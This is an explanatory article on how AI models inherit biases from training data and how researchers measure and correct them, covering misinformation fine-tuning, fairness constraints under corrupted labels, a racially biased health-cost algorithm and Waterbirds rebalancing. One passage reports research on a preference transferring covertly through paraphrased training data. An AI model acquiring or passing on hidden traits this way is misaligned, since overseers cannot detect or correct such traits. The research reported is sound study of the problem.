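# Correcting the Biases That AI Models Learn from Training Data

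## What does it mean for a model to learn an error from its data?

Artificial intelligence models learn from records that people have made, such as web pages, photographs, medical files and past hiring decisions. These records contain stereotypes, lopsided samples and false statements about groups of people, all of which a model can reproduce in its answers and decisions. Computer scientists usually call this problem algorithmic bias. They use the term debiasing for any intervention meant to reduce a model's unwarranted dependence on group membership, whether it changes the training data, the model's internal computations or how the model responds. Debiasing is meant to correct an epistemic error, which is a fault in what the model has learned or how it infers. The error can be a false belief, a distorted estimate, or the improper use of a group statistic to decide an individual case.

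### How a model learns

A neural network takes in a sentence or an image as numbers, multiplies and adds them in successive layers, and produces a probability for each possible output in the last layer. In a language model, the possible outputs are the tokens (words or word fragments) that could come next, and in a classifier they are labels, such as "will repay the loan". The network's weights are the numbers it multiplies by, and they stay fixed once training ends. Its activations are the intermediate numbers it computes for a particular input, also called its representation of that input.

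Training starts from random weights. For each example, the training program compares the network's probabilities with the actual next word or the recorded label, then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that makes the recorded answer more probable. The measure of error is usually the cross-entropy loss, which is the average of −log p(x) over the training examples, where p(x) is the probability that the model gives to example x.

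Suppose that 70 of 100 sentences about a mechanic continue with "he" and 30 with "she". If the model gives "he" the probability q, its average loss is −0.7 log q − 0.3 log(1 − q), which is smallest at q = 0.7, when the model's probabilities match the proportions in the text. The formula does not depend on whether 70% of mechanics are men, or on whether anyone should guess a particular mechanic's sex from the job. The same calculation applies if the two continuations are a false and a true version of a news story.

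In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) prove that a model can learn to make errors even from error-free text. They regard it as too obvious to need a proof that a model will repeat falsehoods in its training text. Training pushes a model towards calibration, a match between its probabilities and the frequencies in the text, because if its probabilities for likely statements were systematically too high or too low, rescaling them would lower the loss. No pattern connects a person to a birthday, and if a fifth of the birthdays in the data appear exactly once, a model fresh from this training should get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong. So a wrong answer about a group of people does not by itself show that the answer came from the training text.

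### False claims, distorted records, misused statistics

Errors that come from the data need different kinds of correction. The simplest case is a false claim that many documents repeat. During Australia's 2019–20 bushfires, people posted on Facebook that police in New South Wales had arrested 183 arsonists. In fact, the police had taken legal action against 183 people for various matters and had charged 24 over fires allegedly lit on purpose. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, trained a language model on such posts and asked it for summaries, opinions and briefings about the fires. The model mentioned arson arrests in 15 of 36 answers, compared with 1 of 36 after training on neutral text and 3 of 36 after training on corrected versions of the posts. Ten of the twelve prompts never mentioned arson. False medical claims about race are errors of the same sort. To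 correct such an error, somebody has to know the truth from a source outside the data, in this case a police update, and the correction has to apply wherever the model uses the claim.

A distorted record is harder to spot, because every entry in it may be genuine. Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan (2025), in *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models*, examined about 450,000 photographs of celebrities from the film database IMDb whose true ages were on record. The women were on average 6.5 years younger than the men. US Census figures show no systematic age difference between women and men in the workforce, so a model that learns what working women look like from such pictures will misjudge their age. This distortion comes from who gets photographed and posted. Labels can also distort a record. Fazelpour and Danks (2021), in *Algorithmic bias*, describe a university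 that trains a model to predict student success. If the measure of success includes teachers' informal assessments, the model learns to predict the teachers' opinions, including their prejudices. Developers run a similar risk when they use a proxy label, a recorded quantity that stands in for the one that matters. For example, a health algorithm may predict the cost of care instead of illness. Correcting a distorted record requires either an independent measurement, such as the census, or enough knowledge of how the distortion arose to undo it.

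In the remaining case, the data are accurate and the sample is representative. In *Algorithmic Bias*, Gabbrielle Johnson imagines a program that classifies people as good or bad with computers, and supposes that older people are in fact worse with them on average. Even carefully collected data will then lead the program to mark down a retired software engineer because of age. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* shows the same gap between group and individual. A risk score of 0.7 is accurate if seven of every ten people who receive it go on to reoffend, but the prediction is wrong for the other three. Deleting the statistic about age would be a poor correction, since it is true and someone planning computer classes for pensioners may need it. A developer would want the model to report the average when a user asks for it and to ignore age when assessing the engineer's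 CV. That requires a judgment about which uses of the statistic are legitimate, which more data cannot provide.

### What makes something a bias

Fazelpour and Danks define algorithmic bias broadly, as systematic deviation from some norm. The bias is statistical, moral or social depending on the norm, and a model can meet one norm while violating another. Suppose racism holds some students back at a university. A model that accurately predicts lower success for them is statistically unbiased, because its predictions match the record, but rejecting applicants based on those predictions may still be morally indefensible. The purpose of the predictions also matters. Predicted first-year grades might shut out minority students if the university uses them for admissions, but benefit the same students if it uses them to decide who gets extra support.

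The norms can also conflict mathematically. Many US courts use a tool called COMPAS to estimate the risk that a defendant will reoffend. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Black and white defendants with the same score were equally likely to reoffend, which COMPAS's makers took as the test of fairness. But among people who did not reoffend, Black defendants were much more likely to have received a high score. In a hypothetical example, 50 of 100 people in group A reoffend and 20 of 100 in group B. A tool flags 50 people in A and 20 in B, and is right about four in five of them in both groups. It therefore wrongly flags 10 of the 50 people in A who would not reoffend (20%), but only 4 of the 80 in B (5%). Computer scientists proved in 2016 that, outside very unusual cases, no imperfect tool can satisfy both standards when the groups' underlying rates differ. An instruction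 to remove bias therefore needs to specify which norm the tool should meet.

Johnson asks what a bias is inside the system that has it. In Johnson's toy program, each person in the training data is a point on a line, placed by age and labeled as good or bad with computers. To classify a newcomer, the program finds the five nearest points and gives the newcomer the label most of them have. It classifies people as if it followed a rule that old people are bad with computers, though no line of its code contains that rule. The program doesn't need to record age to do this. When Johnson replaces age with trust in Fox News, whose viewers have a median age of 65, the program labels much the same people as bad with computers.

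*Varieties of Bias* (Johnson 2024) extends the point to people. It describes three evaluators who turn down Mary's application to graduate school in mathematics. Mr. T has written books arguing that women are worse at abstract thought. Ms. O is sincerely egalitarian but somehow finds Mary unsuitable. MatGPT is a program trained on data about which past students went on to successful careers, and most of those students were men. All three get from "woman" to "unsuitable", Mr. T by an explicit belief, Ms. O by an unconscious association and MatGPT by calculating similarity. On Johnson's account, a bias is whatever leads to one conclusion where the evidence allows several. Human vision has one too, the usually correct assumption that light comes from above. The philosopher Thomas Kelly disagrees, at least about the word's ordinary meaning, and treats bias as a departure from a genuine norm and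 so as a fault. Whichever of them is right about the word, Johnson's account raises a problem for debiasing, because a model may discriminate even if a developer who searches it for a stereotype to delete finds none.

*AI biases as asymmetries* (2025) adopts Kelly's idea that a bias breaks some relevant symmetry. Many asymmetries are harmless or useful, since groups differ and a model that described them all identically would be inaccurate. On this view, an asymmetry is unacceptable if it makes the model inaccurate, treats people unfairly, or violates a valid ideal of reasoning. These criteria sort inherited errors fairly well. False claims and distorted records are inaccurate. A true statistic about a group is accurate, but people disagree about whether a given use of it is unfair or violates an ideal of reasoning. Part of the disagreement comes from confusing two tasks that Edenberg and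 Wood (2023) distinguish in *An Epistemic Lens on Algorithmic Fairness*, describing the world as it is and designing a fairer one. Estimating how many engineers are women belongs to the first task, and choosing pictures for a children's book about careers arguably belongs to the second.

### Do data simply pass their bias on?

Most discussions assume that bias passes from society into the data and from the data into the model. In *Is algorithmic bias a data problem?*, the philosopher Kino Zhao (2026) points out a tension between this assumption and the philosophy of data. Philosophers who study data largely reject the idea that data have essential features which every analysis preserves, yet the assumption treats social bias as such a feature, one that survives even analyses designed to remove it. Zhao made the same case in a 2024 talk, announced by the University of Alberta, against the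 assumption that algorithms are "bias-preserving processes".

Good evidence supports Zhao's view. In *Moving Beyond "Algorithmic Bias is a Data Problem"*, Hooker (2021) rejects the belief that a model merely reflects its dataset. According to a summary of Hooker's argument, how long developers train a model and whether they use differential privacy (a technique that adds noise to protect individual records) can change its accuracy for under-represented groups, even when the data stays the same.

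In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave language models a few arithmetic problems whose answers ran 1, 2, 3, and then asked for 68 − 60. Copying the pattern gives 4, and doing the arithmetic gives 8. The open model OLMo3-32B scored 81% on this test after 2.17 trillion tokens of training, 0% after 2.19 trillion and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion, although its training data were randomly shuffled. The models swung in a similar way between what is true and what sounds true, for example on whether a day on Mercury lasts longer than a year there, which it does. These are small artificial tests, and none concerns social groups. Wen and colleagues also suspect that the data in each stretch of training determine which mechanism dominates inside the network, in which case the data would partly explain the swings. Even so, such swings are hard to reconcile with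 the idea that training data have a fixed effect on a model.

The regularity of the results supports the other side. In a 2017 experiment that Johnson describes, Caliskan and colleagues trained software on 840 billion words from the web and found that it associated women's names more with family words than with career words, and stereotypically African American names with unpleasant words. Guilbeault and colleagues found the association between women and youth in nine language models. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) instructed one model to love a certain animal, had it paraphrase texts, and trained a second model on the paraphrases. The second model's preference for the animal rose by up to 19 percentage points, and the preference transferred even through texts that contradicted it. This looks like preservation, but *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*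 (2026) attributes this kind of hidden transfer to LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains only a small set of added weights. If that is right, whether a trait transfers depends on the training method as well as the data, which supports Zhao's view.

Johnson's argument about proxies largely resolves the tension, because it shows how bias can persist without being an essential feature of data. Information about age or race is spread across names, postcodes, hobbies and turns of phrase, and the training objective rewards the use of any of them that predicts the recorded answer. If one is removed, the model uses the next best predictor. So Zhao is right that bias is not guaranteed to pass from data to model, even though it does so repeatedly, as the usual account holds. It follows that developers can intervene in the training as well as in the data, and that deleting one sensitive column will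 seldom be enough.

### Three basic measurements

The most direct check is the counterfactual pair test, which compares a model's decisions on two inputs that differ only in a group attribute, such as the name on a résumé. If a model invites 120 of 200 applicants to interview under men's names and 100 of the same 200 under women's names, the gap is 10 percentage points. Guilbeault and colleagues ran a related test on ChatGPT. It wrote 40,000 CVs for 54 occupations and made the women 1.6 years younger than the men on average, according to *Gender and age stereotypes are reinforced by the internet and AI* on the science site Zientzia.eus. When ChatGPT rated the résumés, it gave older men higher marks. A pair test detects dependence only on what the tester swaps, so a model can show no gap when names are swapped and still sort applicants by sex using a detail left unchanged, such as a women's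 football club.

An implicit association test measures bias indirectly, from how readily a person or model pairs group words with attributes. Psychologists designed it for people, timing them as they sort words. Researchers testing a model look at its word pairings instead, much as Caliskan and colleagues did. If a model matches women's names with family words in 80 of 100 trials and men's names in 40 of 100, the difference is 40 percentage points. The test can detect associations in a model that never states a stereotype when asked directly, but researchers disagree about how well it predicts the model's decisions.

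Worst-group accuracy is a model's accuracy on the group for which it does worst. If a model correctly classifies 882 of 900 photographs of lighter-skinned people and 68 of 100 photographs of darker-skinned people, its overall accuracy is 95%, but its worst-group accuracy is 68%. The measure needs correct labels, so it is of little help when the labels themselves are distorted.

### Repair and masking

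Each of these measurements covers only the behaviour that somebody thought to test. The value of any debiasing method therefore depends on whether it repairs an error or masks it. A repair removes the error's influence on the model's judgments, including in situations that the developers did not test. Masking stops the error from showing in the tested outputs while it still influences other behaviour. A bank that removes race from its loan data but leaves the postcodes in has probably masked the problem. Edenberg and Wood similarly ask for changes that address a harm at its source and do not merely shift it to new domains. In Stanford University's (2025) report on the study of age and gender, the researchers criticised companies for relying too much on simplistic filters.

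The bushfire experiment shows how an error can become harder to detect. Tian and Rizoiu asked their model how many people had been charged over deliberately lit fires, and checked whether its answer fell above or below 50 and 100. As training went on, replies giving the false figure of 183 fell from 22 of 48 to 3 of 48, so an auditor searching for "183" would have reported an improvement. But wrong decisions rose from 78 of 96 to 86 of 96, because the model now gave other numbers that were also far too high. Models that had never seen the posts got 68 of 96 wrong, so the posts explain only some of the wrong decisions.

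Tian and Rizoiu then tested a deliberate correction. They trained a small model on false statements such as "The capital of France is Berlin" in place of the true ones, then trained it on the true ones. When asked directly, the corrected model favoured the right capital in at least 96.4% of comparisons. They also asked it seven yes-or-no questions, such as whether the capital of France is one of four named cities, and used a fixed rule to pick one of eight cities from its answers. This picked the right city 10.8% of the time, slightly worse than chance, compared with 88.4% for a model that received the same correction but had never learned the falsehoods.

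After the correction, only 25 of the 825 games ended on the false capital, and the yes-or-no answers were close to random, so the lasting damage was mostly to the model's ability to use the fact, rather than a hidden belief that Berlin is the capital of France. This result comes from only three runs. When the training data contained both the false statements and the true ones, as web data usually does, the model chose correctly in 88.8% of games before the correction and 82.7% after it. Tian and Rizoiu have not yet tested whether keeping the true statements in the data made the difference.

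## When can the truth be recovered from biased data?

A developer can correct a model's mistake about the capital of France because the right answer is easy to look up. Records about people can seldom be checked this way. A company's files show whom its managers rated highly, but not who would have done well under a fairer manager. Computer scientists have found that a model can sometimes learn the truth even from badly wrong records, but only if the developer makes the right assumption about how they went wrong.

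### A model of corrupted records

Blum and Stangl (2019), in *Recovering from Biased Data*, imagine a model that has to pick out qualified people, say for a loan or a college place, from an advantaged group A and a disadvantaged group B. The records for group A are accurate. The records for group B can be distorted by under-sampling, which leaves out some qualified members, or by label flips, which record some qualified members as unqualified, as would happen if a prejudiced manager scored their résumés. Both errors affect qualified members of B at random, regardless of their other characteristics.

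Suppose group A has 3,000 people and group B has 1,000, and half of each group is qualified. Half of the applications in each group look strong. In both groups, 80% of the people with strong applications are qualified, compared with 20% of those with weak ones. The most accurate rule is to accept the strong applications and reject the weak ones, which is wrong about one person in five. Now suppose the records list 40% of the qualified people in group B as unqualified.

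| Group B | People | Truly qualified | Qualified according to the records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong applications | 500 | 400 | 240 |
| Weak applications | 500 | 100 | 60 |
| Total | 1,000 | 500 | 300 |

Only 30% of group B now appears qualified in the data, instead of 50%. Of the 500 strong applicants, 260 appear unqualified. A model trained only to minimize errors on these records will reject everyone in group B, because rejecting everyone produces 300 errors when measured against the records, while the best rule appears to produce 320.

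Equalising the group sizes does not help. If the developer counts every member of group B three times, so that both groups carry the same weight, the data contain 3,000 people from B, of whom 900 appear qualified. That is still 30%, and most strong applicants still appear unqualified. Rebalancing addresses a shortage of examples, such as too few images of people from some group, but here the labels are wrong.

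### How an equal-opportunity constraint can find the best rule

An equal-opportunity constraint requires the model to accept the same share of qualified people from each group. The developer has to check this on the corrupted records, the only ones available. In the example, the best rule passes because it accepts 80% of the people recorded as qualified in each group (1,200 of 1,500 in group A and 240 of 300 in group B).

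The model can no longer reject all of group B without also rejecting all of group A, which would produce 1,800 errors according to the records, compared with 920 for the best rule. Training under the constraint therefore finds the best rule, and the developer doesn't need to know the flip rate. The method works because the labels are flipped at random. The people in group B who are still recorded as qualified are a representative sample of all its qualified members, so the share of them that a rule accepts accurately estimates the share it accepts of all qualified members.

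Blum and Stangl's theorem says when this happens. Let r be group B's share of the population and e the error rate of the best rule. Let q and u be the shares of qualified and unqualified members of group B who remain in the data, and f the share of those qualified members whose labels flip. Training under the constraint recovers the best rule if both of these conditions hold:

(1 − r)(1 − 2e) + r[q(1 − e)(1 − 2f) − u·e] > 0

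(1 − r)(1 − 2e) + r[u(1 − e) − q·e(1 − 2f)] > 0

The first condition means that the best rule makes fewer apparent errors than rejecting everyone, and the second means that it makes fewer than accepting everyone. In the example, r is 0.25, e is 0.2, f is 0.4, and q and u are both 1, so the two expressions come to 0.44 and 0.64. Both conditions hold however severe the bias is if group B makes up at most a quarter of the population, the best rule errs in fewer than a third of cases, and some correct records of qualified members remain. In the example, the method would still work if 90% of the labels had flipped.

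Here the fairness constraint improves accuracy, measured against the truth, although people usually expect such constraints to reduce it. But the theorem makes strong assumptions. The best rule must accept the same share of each group and have the same error rate in both, which implies that the groups contain equal shares of qualified people. Its errors must be spread evenly, and the data must be plentiful. The bias must also depend only on group and qualification. If a manager mainly marks down qualified people from unfamiliar colleges, those who keep their correct labels are no longer a representative sample of qualified people, and the argument above no longer holds.

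### Why similar constraints can fail

Equalized odds is a stricter constraint that also requires the model to accept the same share of unqualified people from each group. It works as well as equal opportunity when the only problem is that qualified people are missing from the data, but it fails when some qualified people are labeled unqualified. In the example, the best rule accepts 300 of the 1,500 people labeled unqualified in group A (20%) and 260 of the 700 in group B (37%). Of those 260, 160 are actually qualified. Accepting them counts as a mistake under equalized odds, so the constraint rules out the best rule.

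Demographic parity requires the model to accept the same share of each whole group. Blum and Stangl give a case in which half of each group is qualified and the model can identify qualified people perfectly, but half of the qualified members of group B are missing from the data. The best rule accepts half of group A but only a third of the remaining members of group B, so it violates demographic parity.

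Reweighting, which gives some examples more influence in training, can undo either fault on its own. In the flip example, group A's rate is 50%, so the developer gives each apparently qualified member of group B a weight of 7/3 to bring B's rate to 50% too. The model then learns the best rule, because the 240 apparently qualified strong applicants in group B count as 560 and outweigh the other 260, while among weak applicants the apparently unqualified still outweigh the apparently qualified.

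Reweighting can fail when both faults occur together. Suppose that 200 of 800 people in group B are qualified, that half of those 200 have the wrong label, and that two thirds of the unqualified people are missing from the data. The data then contain 400 people, of whom 100 appear to be qualified. That is 25%, the same as the true rate, so reweighting changes nothing. If slightly more than half of the qualified people had the wrong label, the model would reject all of them. An equal opportunity constraint still yields the best rule in this case.

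Sharma and Deshpande (2023), in *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?*, extend the theorem. They prove that its two conditions are necessary as well as sufficient, and that the best rule's error rate may vary from person to person if it stays below a limit and the groups' true rates remain equal. They obtain a similar guarantee for arbitrary data if the model may decline to judge uncertain cases, which it could pass to a human. The guarantee also extends to restricted types of model if the best model remains the best when the data change slightly, and if qualified and unqualified members of group B go missing at nearly the same rate.

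Sharma and Deshpande also give conditions under which demographic parity succeeds. These appear to cover Blum and Stangl's counterexample, probably because Sharma and Deshpande compare acceptance rates over all of group B rather than over the people left in the data. They also find that equal opportunity eventually stops working if the same corruption repeats, as when each round of decisions supplies the data for the next, and every round also loses some unqualified members of group B. They say their models of bias are too simple to represent historical and social biases accurately.

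### What the data cannot settle

If the developer knows the flip rate, they can recover the true rates by division. The recorded rate in group B is the true rate multiplied by 0.6, so the true rate is 0.3 / 0.6 = 50%. Likewise, the recorded rate of 48% for strong applicants becomes 80%. The developer still can't tell which 200 people have the wrong label, but a model can find the best rule from the rates alone. Guerdan, Coston and colleagues (2023) developed a method that uses known error rates in this way while also correcting for the effects of past decisions on the outcomes.

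The same records could also come from a world in which no labels flipped and only 300 of the 1,000 people in group B are qualified, 240 with strong applications and 60 with weak ones. They could come from a world in which 40% of the group is qualified and a quarter of the qualified people's labels flipped, or one in which 60% is qualified and half of those labels flipped. Collecting more records in the same way would not show which world is the real one, and neither would a better algorithm, because all of these worlds produce the same data.

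The correct decision depends on which world is real. If there were no flips, only 240 of the 500 strong applicants in group B are qualified, and accepting all 500 causes more errors than rejecting them all. Reweighting group B to match group A would then introduce an error into the model, and the equal-opportunity constraint would also lead to the less accurate rule. Both methods work in the first world because the developer correctly assumed that the groups were equally qualified.

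Evidence from outside the records can show which world is real. An employer could take 70 of the 700 people in group B who count as unqualified and test them properly. About 20 would be qualified in the first world, and none in the second. Blum and Stangl point to a similar check in criminal justice, where arrest rates for some crimes differ greatly between groups that commit them at similar rates. Matt Kusner and Joshua Loftus make the same point about causes in a 2020 article included in Stoyanovich and Wood's university course reader, *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*. Many causal accounts can fit one dataset, so a researcher also needs experiments and expert knowledge to choose between them.

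### The assumptions behind fairness methods

*On the (im)possibility of fairness* (Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian, 2016) had already shown that this problem is general. The paper distinguishes the qualities a decision-maker would like to use, such as an applicant's perseverance, from the measurements available, such as a questionnaire score. Nobody can observe the qualities directly, so a fairness method can guarantee something about them only by assuming how they relate to the measurements.

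Friedler and colleagues describe two such assumptions. The first, "what you see is what you get", is that the measurements are roughly accurate, so people with similar measurements are similar and should receive similar decisions. The second, "we're all equal", is that the groups are essentially alike in the qualities that matter, so large differences between their measurements come from how those qualities were measured. Some research suggests that verbal questions on the SAT, a US college admissions test, work differently for African American students, which would support the second assumption for that test.

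Each assumption justifies a different method. Forcing equal results on the groups treats better-qualified individuals unfairly if the measurements are accurate, but treating people with similar scores alike passes on any distortion in the measurements. In the hiring example, "what you see is what you get" holds in the world without flips, and "we're all equal" holds in the world with them. Friedler and colleagues found that virtually all the fairness methods they reviewed relied on one assumption or the other, usually implicitly.

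"We're all equal" can also express a moral position. Someone may accept that two groups now differ in exam results, but believe that the difference comes from worse schools and should not count against applicants. Testing a sample of applicants could settle whether the groups differ, but not whether the difference should count against them. People often dispute the facts too, including which group differences are real and where they come from.

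### When a health algorithm predicted cost instead of illness

Proxy labels cause similar trouble in practice. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) documents the best-known case. US health systems use commercial risk scores to choose patients for programmes that offer extra care, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. By industry estimates, they apply such tools to about 200 million people a year. Obermeyer's team obtained the scores that one widely used algorithm gave to 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015, along with the patients' medical records and insurance claims.

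The hospital automatically selected patients with risk scores above the 97th percentile for the programme, and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic illnesses and white patients 3.8. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia than white patients with the same scores. A simulation of fairer selection replaced healthier white patients just above the cutoff with sicker Black patients just below it, until the two were equally ill. This raised the share of Black patients among those selected from 17.7% to 46.5%.

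The algorithm's developers had trained it to predict each patient's medical costs in the following year, without using race as an input. Its predictions were accurate for both Black and white patients. At the median score, care went on to cost $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for white patients. But care for Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than care for white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Black patients had less surgery and specialist care, though more emergency visits and dialysis. Obermeyer and co-authors suggest several reasons, including poverty, distrust of the health system and discrimination by doctors. Because less money is spent on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, an accurate forecast of cost underestimates how ill Black patients are.

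A check against the algorithm's own target would therefore have found nothing wrong. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) argues more generally that a model can satisfy group fairness criteria while predicting the wrong quantity. According to *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research*, conventional validation would have approved cost as a reliable measure. Blum and Stangl's method probably would not have helped much either. It needs the patients with correct labels to be a fair sample of all patients in need, but the Black patients with high costs were disproportionately people who had reached an emergency room or needed dialysis.

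Changing the target worked much better. Obermeyer's team trained three new models on the same kinds of data, again without race, and looked at the 3% of patients that each model ranked as most at risk.

| What the model predicted | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic illnesses in the top 3% | Black patients in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
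| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Number of active chronic illnesses | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Predicting illness nearly doubled the share of Black patients, to 26.7%, and the model still found many of the costliest patients. The earlier simulation reached 46.5%, but it used patients' actual later health, which a model has to predict. Doctors had corrected little of the error. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled, and would have made up 18.3% if the hospital had enrolled patients at random within each band of risk scores.

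The algorithm's manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the problem. At the same risk scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic illnesses than white patients. Working with the researchers, the company then tried a target that combined health with cost, which cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758. This comes closer to fixing the problem than adjusting the scores by race would have, because it changes what the model learns to predict. But the fix is incomplete because the health measures also depend on access to care, and a patient who never sees a doctor has no recorded diagnosis.

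### What hospitals have done since

According to *Unabashed Bias* (2021), New York's financial and health regulators wrote to the algorithm's developer about the study on the day it appeared. Two years later, in *Algorithmic Bias Playbook*, Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues (2021) reported on their work with dozens of organisations, including insurers, hospitals and government agencies. They had found models trained to predict the wrong target far more often than models that failed because their data contained too few people from some group. One emergency triage score partly measured how many resources a patient was likely to use, which varies with race and insurance. Appointment systems predicted who would miss appointments, without separating people who chose not to come from people who could not get there.

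The playbook advises developers to write down what an ideal algorithm would predict, then compare that quantity between patients from different groups who receive the same score. No routine check can replace this step, because software can't determine what the developer wanted to predict. A newer tool called AEquity can help compare candidate targets, but people still have to propose them. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* used it to compare total cost, avoidable cost and chronic illness, and it identified the less biased choice from only 1,024 patients.

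*Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* argues that adding inputs can make a model worse when it is trained on a proxy label, though developers often assume that more information can only help. For example, when cost stands in for illness, an input that mainly reflects access to care can improve the forecast of cost but make it a worse guide to illness. If the target is right, race or postcode may help a model predict it, according to the playbook.

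It is unclear how widely hospitals have adopted this. According to the University of Minnesota School of Public Health, about 65% of US hospitals in a 2023 survey used AI-assisted predictive models, and 79% of those used them to identify high-risk outpatients, but fewer than half had checked their models for bias. A US government brief, ASTP (2025), found that 71% of hospitals used such models in 2024 and that most of those hospitals evaluated them for bias, though fewer did so for all or most of their models. These figures may overstate how well patients are protected, because a hospital that compares predicted with actual costs could count that as an evaluation, and the 2019 algorithm would have passed it.

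## Does rebalancing images make vision models rely on the right features?

A model can learn the wrong rule even when every label in its training data is correct. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) cites the example of neural networks that were trained to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays but relied on metal tokens that particular hospitals place in their images. A token can help a model guess the diagnosis if pneumonia is more common at some hospitals than at others, but it isn't a sign of the disease. Computer scientists use the term spurious correlation for a feature that predicts the answer in the training data but doesn't make that answer correct, and they say a model that relies on one has learned a shortcut. The usual remedy is rebalancing, which resamples or reweights the training examples so that under-represented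 groups or combinations count for more.

### A shortcut that is right 95% of the time

Much of the research on shortcuts uses Waterbirds, a dataset that Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built for *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto pictures of forests, lakes and oceans. Models trained on the dataset have to tell waterbirds, such as gulls and mallards, from landbirds. In the training images, about 95% of waterbirds appear against water, and about the same share of landbirds appear against land.

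| Training images | On land | On water |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbirds | 56 | 1,057 |

A model that classifies birds by the background alone is right on 4,555 of the 4,795 images, or 95%. It is wrong on the other 240, so its worst-group accuracy is zero. The 56 waterbirds on land make up only 1.2% of the images, so classifying them correctly does little to reduce the average loss that the model is trained to minimize.

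Real networks use the bird to some extent. When Sagawa and colleagues trained one in the standard way, it classified every training image correctly and got 97.3% of new images right on average, but only 60.0% in the worst group. It had learned the right answers for the 56 training images of waterbirds on land without learning a rule that worked for other images of them. In *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) attribute this pattern to memorization, since a network can use the shortcut for most images and memorize the exceptions.

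### Resampling and reweighting

The simplest remedy is subsampling, which discards images until every group is the same size. It keeps all 56 waterbirds on land and a random 56 images from each of the other groups, 224 images in total. Each background then has as many waterbirds as landbirds, so it no longer helps to predict the type of bird. Idrissi and colleagues reached a worst-group accuracy of 89.1% this way, even though they discarded the other 4,571 images.

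A developer can also keep every image and draw from the four groups equally often. Each waterbird on land then appears about 62 times as often as each landbird on land. With resampling, Sagawa and colleagues raised worst-group accuracy to 88.0%, compared with 63.7% for standard training tuned with equal care. Reweighting instead makes a mistake on a waterbird on land count 62 times as much as one on a landbird on land. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) point out in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* that the two methods are equivalent on average.

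Both work less well in networks large enough to memorize their training data. Once a network fits every image almost perfectly, its loss on each image is close to zero, and multiplying that loss by 62 still leaves it close to zero. *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (2020) found that making a network larger increased its worst-group error under reweighting but reduced it under subsampling. In one test, models had to recognise blond hair in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. A large network trained on a subsample had a worst-group error of 15.1%, compared with 25.6% for a smaller network trained with reweighting. Collecting more data may therefore make a model worse if the extra images mostly repeat the common combinations.

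### Training for the worst group

Reweighting sets the weights in advance from the size of each group, but a small group is not always a hard one. Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, changes the weights during training according to how badly the model is doing on each group. It replaces the average loss with the loss of the worst group:

minimize over θ: max over g of L_g(θ)

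Here θ stands for the network's parameters and L_g for its average loss on group g. The training program starts by giving the four groups equal weight. As it works through the images, it multiplies each group's weight by e^(η × loss), where η is a small step size, and rescales the weights to add up to one. It then updates the network, counting each group's images in proportion to that group's weight.

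Suppose the loss is 0.1 for landbirds on land, 0.4 for landbirds on water, 1.2 for waterbirds on land and 0.2 for waterbirds on water. If η is 1, larger than researchers would normally choose, one round changes the weights from 25% each to 15%, 21%, 47% and 17%, respectively. Nearly half of the next update goes towards waterbirds on land. As the network improves on them, their weight grows more slowly and other groups can catch up.

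Group DRO fails if the network can memorize every training image, because even the worst group's training loss then falls to almost zero. On CelebA, Sagawa and colleagues found that it scored 41.1% on the worst group, the same as standard training. They solved the problem with a strong penalty on large weights, a form of regularization that stops the network from fitting every training image. The network then has to trade accuracy on one group for accuracy on another. With this penalty on Waterbirds, standard training did well on the common groups at the expense of the rare one and scored 21.3% on the worst group, while group DRO scored 84.6%.

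Sagawa and colleagues then added a term C/√n to the loss of each group, where n is the number of training images in the group and C is a constant the developer chooses. The term is about eight times as large for the 56 waterbirds on land as for the 3,498 landbirds on land, because good results on a few training images are a poor guide to results on new ones. This raised worst-group accuracy to 90.5%, and a wider search over settings brought it to 91.4%. Average accuracy was lower than with standard training (93.5% versus 97.0%) because the model no longer used a shortcut that usually works.

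Adjusting the weights during training matters more on some tasks than on others. On a task where models judge whether two sentences contradict each other, and words such as "never" act as the shortcut, resampling scored 64.8% on the worst group, slightly below standard training at 66.4%. Group DRO, which adjusts the weights during training, scored 77.7%.

### What last-layer retraining reveals

None of these results shows why the standard model fails. It might never have learned what a waterbird looks like, or it might have learned this but relied more on the background. Kirichenko and colleagues tested the second possibility.

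An image classifier's features are the activations that reach its last layer, which multiplies each one by a weight and adds the results. In a network with only two features, the first might be +1 for a waterbird and −1 for a landbird, and the second +1 for a water background and −1 for land. If the bird feature has a weight of 1 and the background feature a weight of 2, a waterbird on land scores 1 − 2 = −1, and the network classifies it as a landbird. Changing the weights to 2 and 0.2 raises the score to 1.8, so the network classifies the bird correctly without having learned anything new about birds.

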